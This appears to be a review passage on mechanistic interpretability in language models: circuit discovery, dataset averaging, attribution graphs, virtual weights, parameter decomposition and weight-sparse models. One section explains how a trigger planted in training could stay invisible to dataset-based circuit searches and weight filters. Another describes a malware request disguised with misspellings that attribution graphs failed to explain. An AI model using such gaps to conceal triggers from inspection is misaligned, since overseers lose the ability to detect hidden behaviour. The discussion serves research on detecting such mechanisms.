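The same computation can look sparse or spread out depending on how a researcher divides the model. When Arora and colleagues studied the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLPs' output vectors. They suggest this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, whereas each output coordinate mixes many neurons. Their circuit of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement depends on using neurons as the unit.

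Although Arora and colleagues needed few neurons, they needed roughly 100,000 edges between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. The IOI circuits from *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, by contrast, have under 4% of the edges but most of the components. The neuron circuits can also be too large to understand easily. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the search selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with clear meanings. Suppressing the group of neurons for Texas made the model name the capitals of other states, so at least some of the neurons had the expected role.

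Researchers can also use directions as the unit of analysis, and a step that is spread over many heads may then be compact. In the in-context learning circuit, about twenty heads store the class of each example, and none supplies more than 5% of the effect. But for any one task, all of these heads write along a single direction in the residual stream.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the attention architecture matters more than model size. In standard attention, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several query heads share one set. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, and counted how many heads he had to remove to cause 80% of the possible damage.

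| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated random sequences | More than 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Factual recall | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The difference is large, but the counts are not directly comparable. Disabling one shared set of keys and values in these Qwen models affects six or seven query heads at once. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first layer. Disabling it could disrupt all later computation, so the result shows that the tasks need that head, but not that it performs most of the computation. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data and methods, and that only matched models could isolate the effect of attention.

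The in-context learning results also suggest that grouped-query attention does not always produce compact circuits. All three models that Gao and Gao studied use it, yet they spread the reading step over many query heads. In Qwen3-4B, however, three of the 72 shared key-value groups in the reader layers carried about half of the information about which label to copy. Grouped-query attention can therefore create bottlenecks in a computation that still involves dozens of heads.

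Whether a search tests single heads or groups of heads can change what it finds. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao removed 288 heads one at a time, and 271 of them changed the margin by no more than 0.03. Removing the 24 top-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90, and removing the 20 top-ranked readers together lowered it by 0.56. A search that tested single heads and ignored effects of 0.03 or less would have discarded at least 27 of those 44 heads.

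## Circuits found on one set of inputs and tested on others

Most circuit searches score each connection by its average effect over a dataset, so a connection that contributes a little on every prompt can get the same low score as one that contributes a lot on only a few.

### What an average over prompts hides

A search has no access to a task except through the prompts that a researcher chose to represent it. For each connection e, the usual score over n prompts is

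score(e) = (1/n) Σ s(e; xᵢ)

where s(e; xᵢ) is the connection's estimated effect on prompt xᵢ. Suppose connection A has an effect of 1 on 1% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, while connection B has an effect of 0.05 on every prompt. A averages 0.01 and B averages 0.05, so a search that keeps only the top-ranked connections takes B first and may drop A. If the model's whole answer on the rare prompts depends on A, the circuit fails on them, but its average faithfulness falls by only about 0.01. A circuit can lose that much and still reach the usual target of 80 or 85%.

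Sampling more prompts from the same source doesn't help, because A still averages 0.01. To overtake B, A would have to matter on more than 5% of the prompts. If the model relied on A for half the prompts in another researcher's dataset, A would score 0.5, and that researcher might call it the main mechanism. The model is the same in both cases, so any circuit is specific to the dataset used to find it. Effects can also cancel. A connection that raises the right answer's score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero, although it matters on all of them.

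In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much circuits vary from prompt to prompt, using six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of parts with the highest scores as the circuit. They then listed the parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half the prompts. This shared list covered a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons.

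Neither figure shows how many mechanisms a task involves. Some of the disagreement between neuron circuits may come from the scoring, since two scoring methods often produced different circuits for the same task. Even when the circuits were made of whole components, their overlap was only 0.23 (the parts in both circuits as a fraction of the parts in either). The agreement between component circuits is also less informative than it looks, because the circuits for every task contained much the same MLPs. With EAP-IG scores, ablating a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

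The same heads can also function differently on different prompts. Franco (2026) found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that circuits for single IOI prompts form distinct clusters. Heads receive different signals in each cluster, and these signals correspond to different ways of identifying the right name.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in one dataset to test what happens when the inputs involve more than one mechanism. One task was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits with EAP-IG and kept 5% of the model's edges each time.

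| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task, so the two tasks appear to use different mechanisms. Yet a single circuit found on mixed data from both tasks is faithful to both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher with only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no sign that it combined two mechanisms.

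The result depends on the search method. With EAP, the simpler gradient method, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, although entity binding made up half the dataset. Counting this pair, the mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with EAP. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that such merging can happen unnoticed.

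They also varied the proportions in steps of 10%. In Llama, the mixed EAP-IG circuits did about as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone, even when the task made up a small share of the data. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mixture with sequence completion reached 88% of the IOI circuit's score once IOI made up 30% of the data, and matched it at 40%. A mechanism used on a minority of inputs can therefore survive averaging. But the smallest share they tested was 10%, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a mechanism that matters on 1% of prompts.

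### When variants of one task need different circuits

Researchers are more likely to overlook differences within a task than to mix addition with entity binding by accident, so Rai and colleagues also wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of label. For example, one IOI variant replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower on the new variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

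Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. The largest gaps came from entity binding with eight items in eight boxes, where the prompts can be identical except for the letter of the box in the question. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while a circuit found on questions about the eighth scored 0.93 on them. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own questions, but the detailed results give 0.80.) The circuit for the eighth item did transfer to questions about the first, scoring 1.22.

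A one-way failure could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that two mechanisms partly overlap. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs that failed both ways as their strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. Three of these pairs compare the eighth position with an earlier one. The other four are IOI pairs, and changing names to letters caused a two-way failure in all three models.

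Most of these failures are partial. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit, and the circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. In the most marginal case, the shortfall in one direction was 5.9 percentage points and the threshold was 5.3. The threshold allows only for the choice of test prompts, not for how much a score would change if the researchers repeated the search on fresh prompts of the same kind, and that variation can be large. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58. The overlap for the seven pairs was lower, at 0.30 to 0.48, but the difference is smaller than it would be if they were compared with identical circuits.

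### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose Data-driven Circuit Discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups and then searches each group separately. A program scores every edge on each prompt and marks the smallest set of edges that carries 99% of the total score. It compresses each prompt's pattern of marks to 20 numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar patterns. In the earlier example, connection A would score 1 within a group of prompts that use it, so the search would no longer discard it.

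In all three models, when the dataset mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants within the seven pairs whose circuits had not transferred in either direction. For four of those pairs, the clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random grouping produced a visible boundary for two of the seven. But for pairs whose circuits had transferred in at least one direction, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

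The method also produced too many clusters when it set the number automatically. It split datasets with two or three variants into a median of ten clusters, so the researchers set the number to match the variants they had written. Nobody would know that number for an unfamiliar behaviour. Rare mechanisms are also difficult to find. The search used about 600 prompts, so a mechanism active on 1% of them would appear in about six, which the algorithm would have to group together. Any errors in the edge scores also affect the clusters.

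### New mechanism or new description?

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task fixed. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran each search three times, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

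In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, only slightly less than the 0.39 overlap between circuits from repeated searches within one band. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from rerunning the search, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with a core of edges that the search had selected in all five conditions, and added the edges it had selected in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 under the condition where they had found the added edges and by 0.733 under the others. Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core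 and the full circuit.

They also copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output matched the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The best results came from late layers, where the answer may already be present, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Two different mechanisms could also pass the test if they produced the same kind of answer.

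To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to recall a word from a memorised table. In six models, ablating the attention heads in three of the four layers impaired copying but not recall, while ablating the MLPs in those layers impaired recall but not copying. The overlap between circuits was 0.21 for different rules and 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges unique to one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule.

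A different list of edges does not convincingly show that a second circuit is a new mechanism. The two circuits should differ more than circuits from repeated searches on the same inputs do, and the extra edges should help mainly on the inputs where the researcher found them. If those edges help equally on all inputs, the second circuit is probably another description of the first mechanism. The best evidence is a pair of ablations in the full model, one that harms performance only on the first group of inputs and one that harms it only on the second. These ablations can still mislead if other components compensate.

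The transfer tests must also run only the edges the search selected. Some researchers instead keep every output of any component in the circuit. When Makou and colleagues did this with the core edges, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85, so a circuit could appear to transfer because of connections the search had rejected.

By this standard, the seven pairs from Rai and colleagues are good candidates for separate mechanisms, but transfer scores and edge overlap aren't enough to confirm that. The 86 one-way failures are weaker evidence. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Size can't explain the one-way failures in Rai and colleagues' study, where all circuits had the same number of edges,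 but the Pythia result shows that transfer can fail in one direction without a second mechanism.

The two studies are compatible. Changing word frequency doesn't change what a copying task requires, but asking about the eighth item may require the model to find it in a different way. Makou and colleagues also tested only copying and, in less detail, subject–verb agreement. Their search kept or deleted each edge at all token positions together, so it could have missed mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions.

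### The worst cases within a dataset

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which well-known circuits fail most badly. They tested the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small and a circuit in a four-layer model that completes the list of parameters in a Python function's documentation (its docstring). For each task, they paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 altered ones, ran the circuit on all million pairs, and measured the KL divergence between its output distribution and the full model's, which is zero if the two are identical.

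| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The evidence for this is thin. One sentence about a kiss accounted for four of those six cases, and the other four of the ten all involved a basketball. None involved a ring, although rings were among the dataset's eight objects.

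Some failures also came from the altered prompts. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same altered prompt, which contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually answered "file". The Greater-Than circuit did better, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also made their IOI test harsher than the original by letting the altered prompt change the object and place as well as the names.

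The number of random samples needed for a worst-case claim depends on the percentile and the confidence level. With 1,049 independent samples, a researcher can be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile of the divergence is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. Being 99.9% confident that the sample's 99.95th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99.9th percentile requires 31,236 samples. Even then, the circuit could behave in any way on the worst 0.1% of prompts.

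### Behaviour that no sampled prompt triggers

If a behaviour occurs on a fraction q of prompts, the chance that a random sample of n prompts misses it entirely is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. A researcher would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a search that averages over the dataset would probably still miss the behaviour.

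If the source of the prompts can't produce the trigger, q is zero and no sample will contain the trigger, however large the sample is. The IOI dataset in the worst-case study had only eight objects, so tests on it couldn't show how the circuit handles any other object. A trigger planted in the model during training could be a phrase that no ordinary dataset contains.

Suppose that a neuron is active only when a certain phrase appears, and that none of the sampled prompts contain it. On every sampled prompt the neuron's output is zero, and so is its slope if its input stays well below the activation threshold. Replacing its output with zero, its average or its value on another sampled prompt changes nothing. Grouping the prompts or training a mask over all the edges together doesn't help, because on this dataset the neuron can't be distinguished from one that does nothing. An intervention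 elsewhere in the model might activate it by accident, but the researcher would have no reason to connect the result with the missing phrase.

Some approaches don't need an example of the trigger. Researchers can read certain mechanisms from the weights, as McDougall and colleagues did when they calculated how a copy suppression head would respond to every token in the vocabulary. Formal verification, which Hadad and colleagues used on vision networks, can provide guarantees for untested inputs within a chosen region, but those guarantees don't cover a trigger outside it.

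Another option is to search for the trigger, for example by optimising a prompt until a silent component becomes active or the circuit and the model disagree. This doesn't require knowing the phrase in advance, but an unsuccessful search can't show that no trigger exists. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose building their worst-case measure into circuit discovery, which could make circuits more reliable on unusual prompts. Their experiment only ranked prompts they had already sampled.

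## Explaining one prompt and reading the whole model

To avoid averaging over a dataset, some researchers trace the computation on a single prompt in detail. Others try to read mechanisms from the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, where it helped them study behaviours such as refusing requests and planning ahead.

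They first trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace all of the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training minimises the error in reproducing the MLP outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token.

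A model that runs on the transcoder instead of its MLPs only approximates the original, because small errors build up from layer to layer. Its top prediction matched the original 18-layer model's on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore corrected the approximation for each prompt they studied. They added an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. They also froze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

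On that prompt, the corrected copy has exactly the same activations and output as the original model. The construction guarantees this, so the match is not evidence that the copy works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes every direct effect between features linear:

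influence of source on target = a · w

Here a is the source feature's activation and w is the combined strength of the direct paths to the target, including those through the frozen attention heads. The influences on a feature add up to its input. Suppose one source has an activation of 2 and a w of 1.5, another has an activation of 4 and a w of −0.25, and error terms contribute 0.5. The target's input is then 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the 0.5 from the error terms is unexplained.

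Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. To make the graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much each node influences the output along all paths and removed the least influential nodes and connections. This usually cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. They then manually grouped features with similar roles.

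One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". To test the graph in the original model, the researchers set each group of features to the negative of its usual value. The later groups and the output mostly changed as the graph predicted.

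This test is less demanding than it looks, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed. Only the effects two or more steps later could show that the graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues also found that setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output, and they suspect that their interventions captured only part of the mechanisms.

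### How much of the computation a graph captures

A graph's completeness score is the share of influence that comes from identified features and tokens rather than error terms. It is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' test of whether a circuit is complete. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that a researcher can trace back to the prompt through features alone. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

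The replacement score is lower because one error term anywhere along a path breaks the explanation. If a fifth of every node's input came from error terms, 64% of the influence along two-step paths would be free of error, but only 41% along four-step paths. Cross-layer features help by shortening the paths. On one analogy prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

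However, the shorter paths may not match the model's own. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders contained a path through seven consecutive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph reduced them to features in the first layer. If the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the cross-layer graph gives the right answer by the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same list by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrated the problem in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations.

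To compare mechanisms directly, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original model and in the corrected copy. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The mismatch grew over later layers, and the size of the copy's response became even less accurate than its direction. They froze attention in both models, so the test excluded any further differences that changes in attention would cause.

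In a more encouraging test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influences in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. A graph is therefore fairly good for identifying which features matter, but it predicts the exact effect of an intervention poorly many layers later.

### What a graph leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues published several cases in which their graphs failed to explain the behaviour. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph connects the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the list and to a feature that is active after it. This explains how the model copied the letter, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. The choice depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the researchers take that as given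 when they build the graph.

In another case, someone asked the model to write malware, disguising the request with misspellings and random capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the features behind the refusal to anything in the request. The transcoder probably reconstructs such text poorly because it differs so much from typical prompts. If so, attribution graphs may be least informative on the unusual prompts that a dataset average tends to hide.

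A graph also contains only active features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question concerns a familiar person or fact. If something suppresses them by mistake, the model may invent an answer, and explaining the error requires knowing why they were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictional "Michael Batkin". They had to guess what to compare, because tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt.

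Dormant backup heads pose the same problem. As one remedy, Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that become active after a single ablation, which is similar to how conditional co-ablation exposes backups.

### Explaining where attention goes

Four months later, the Anthropic team addressed the problem with attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head calculates for each pair of positions before it applies softmax. The score depends on the residual stream at both positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

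score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ · Wᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the position receiving information, kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the position supplying it, and Wᵢⱼ is how strongly the head's weights match the two. Bias and error terms make up the rest of the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, to find which scores to examine.

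On the multiple-choice question, the important heads matched "correct answer" features on the text of option B with features at the end of the prompt that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due. The researchers could change the model's answer by suppressing the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to another option. How the model decided that 1945 was correct is still unclear, because error terms hide most of that step.

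The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. The researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" led to the answer, but the differences between the graphs did not explain why one answer was "Yes" and the other "No". The answer depended on which attention heads attended to "banana". One set does so when the colour fits and contributes to a "plausible" feature, while another does so when the colour does not fit and contributes to a "discordant" feature. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' attention was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

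Self-repair complicated these experiments too. Given a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". To prevent this, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. They suspect that later heads had been compensating, as in the Hydra effect.

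The improvement has drawbacks. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with dictionaries of the residual stream at every layer. This makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, and the graph may be even more specific to its prompt. The method also explains each score separately, although a head's attention depends on how the scores compare with one another. A head may attend to one position mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and researchers still have to find such cases by hand.

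### Connections that hold for every prompt

Part of each influence in an attribution graph does not depend on the prompt. When one feature affects another directly through the residual stream, without passing through attention,

direct influence = source activation · virtual weight

The virtual weight measures how closely the direction the source writes matches the direction the target reads. Training fixes both directions, so only the activation changes from prompt to prompt. In principle, a list of all virtual weights would describe the direct connections between features on any input. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes reading circuits from vision models this way.

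Ameisen and colleagues tested the idea on addition. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph from Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Together they produce 95. To see whether the model used this method generally, the researchers ran it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the features that were active on at least ten of the sums and examined the virtual weights between them.

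Most of the connections made sense. For example, one feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and another when they end in 7 and 8. Both feed into features for sums ending in 5. The graph for 36 + 59 shows only the 6-and-9 case, while the virtual weights show how the same method handles other digits.

They also explain why the model needs these intermediate features. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature tried to detect sums equal to 5 by giving each first number x a weight f(x) and each second number y a weight g(y). The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are together equal to the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

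[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too, so the feature would be active on a wrong sum. The model therefore has to detect particular pairs of digits before combining them into a general feature for the result.

Addition is an unusually favourable case, because the researchers could plot each feature's activation on every possible input. They had mistaken the 6-and-9 feature for one that detects sums ending in 5 when they relied on examples from ordinary text. Nobody can list every input for a concept such as a harmful request, so such mistakes would be harder to notice there.

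### Interference weights

Outside such a narrow domain, virtual weights are much harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections were to apparently unrelated features. The likely cause is superposition, in which feature directions overlap, so two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if the model never uses the connection. Researchers call these interference weights.

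Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote those parameters as 331 million virtual weights, which are direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting the final "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

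Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises, on average, when they remove it. For a weight that feeds an output directly,

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p(1 − p)]

where w is the virtual weight, s is the source's activation, p is the probability that the model gives to the target token, and E is an average over the text. A large weight can have almost no effect if its target is never plausible. With the source active at s = 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 scores 0.00008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, a thousand times as much. The "utions" weight was likewise about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved it far down the list and put "E"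 in second place.

Much of the interference is easy to remove. Deleting the least effective 70% of the weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with a total loss of about 3.4. But the remaining 30% is about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so removing every harmful weight would still leave far too many to read. A researcher could read only the 2.4% of weights that provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million for a one-layer model.

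A global reading therefore requires removing interference, because otherwise a meaningless connection can look like the strongest one. But removing interference is not enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and individual features are the wrong units. Suppose a model has learned that a new word can begin after a word ends. If 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one, stating this rule token by token takes a million weights. With one feature for endings and another for beginnings, it would take 2,001. Nobody yet knows how to find units that would simplify a whole model in this way.

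Helpful weights can also be misleading when read one at a time. One feature in the model is active on line breaks in computer code, but no single weight explains this. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, and its weight from the line-break token is small. Position information arriving through attention almost exactly cancels the direct input from positions. Attention also carries information about whether the surrounding text is code. Spaces and similar tokens receive much the same signal as line breaks, but strong negative weights keep the feature inactive on them.

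Identifying interference requires data. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness from about 537 million tokens of training text. A connection that matters only after a trigger phrase absent from that text would have an estimated effectiveness of zero, so their procedure would remove it first. Ameisen and colleagues had filtered virtual weights by how often two features were active together, which has the same weakness. Their filter can also miss suppression, because if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two never appear together. The unfiltered weights apply to every input, but filtering them in these ways makes the explanation local to the dataset used.

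### Splitting up the parameters

Both attribution graphs and virtual weights depend on a transcoder, which may not work the way the original model does. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's own weights into parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this method to all the attention and MLP weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. A leftover term makes the sum exactly equal the original matrix.

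A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts which of them the model needs at each token. Training favours using as few as possible, but the others must be safe to remove in any combination, partly or completely. To enforce this, an optimiser searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, and training then reduces that damage.

A thought experiment in the paper shows why removing all the unneeded parts at once is too weak a test. Suppose someone invents a separate set of weights for each training prompt that gives the right output on that prompt alone, then adds a leftover part so that all the parts sum to the real weights. Each prompt then needs only one part, and the reconstruction is perfect. But the parts are just entries in a lookup table, so they don't explain how the model works. The stricter test rejects them because restoring the parts for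 other prompts would disrupt the output.

The same requirement could in principle let researchers combine local explanations of single prompts into an explanation of a task, and eventually into a global explanation of the model. For example, if one prompt needs parts A and B and another needs B and C, then A, B and C together should still work on both. By contrast, nothing guarantees that two attribution graphs can be combined this way.

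The decomposition produced about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Many subcomponents in the attention layers span several heads, so the method can represent a computation that a search over single heads would split up. Running only the subcomponents marked as needed raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the original model's loss after 12% of its training.

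The main weakness is that removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts changes the output drastically. A search for the most harmful combination reached a KL divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Perfect robustness to such removals may be the wrong goal, because an optimiser can add up tiny random effects from many unused parts until they matter. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough for local explanations to combine reliably.

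The method also still depends on data. The parts add up to the full weights, so the decomposition discards nothing, but a mechanism that no training text activates could end up in the leftover term or in subcomponents that the method treats as unused. Although the parts are global, Bushnaq and colleagues still used attribution graphs to trace how they interact on particular prompts.

### Training models with few connections

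Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything else with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

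In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head uses the first to find the mark and copies the type from the second. These parts have only 41 connections to the whole network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit without choosing the task first.

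Another circuit led to a prediction about untested inputs. The model counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all previous tokens. A long list should dilute that average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. This happened in the full sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. However, the main parts of that circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without prompts from the task.

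*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides further evidence that sparsity helps. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) applies a similar test over the full training distribution, so an explanation has to cover everything a weight does, not just its role in one task.

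The main obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable ordinary models. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second example worked less well, and both involved small models and simple tasks.

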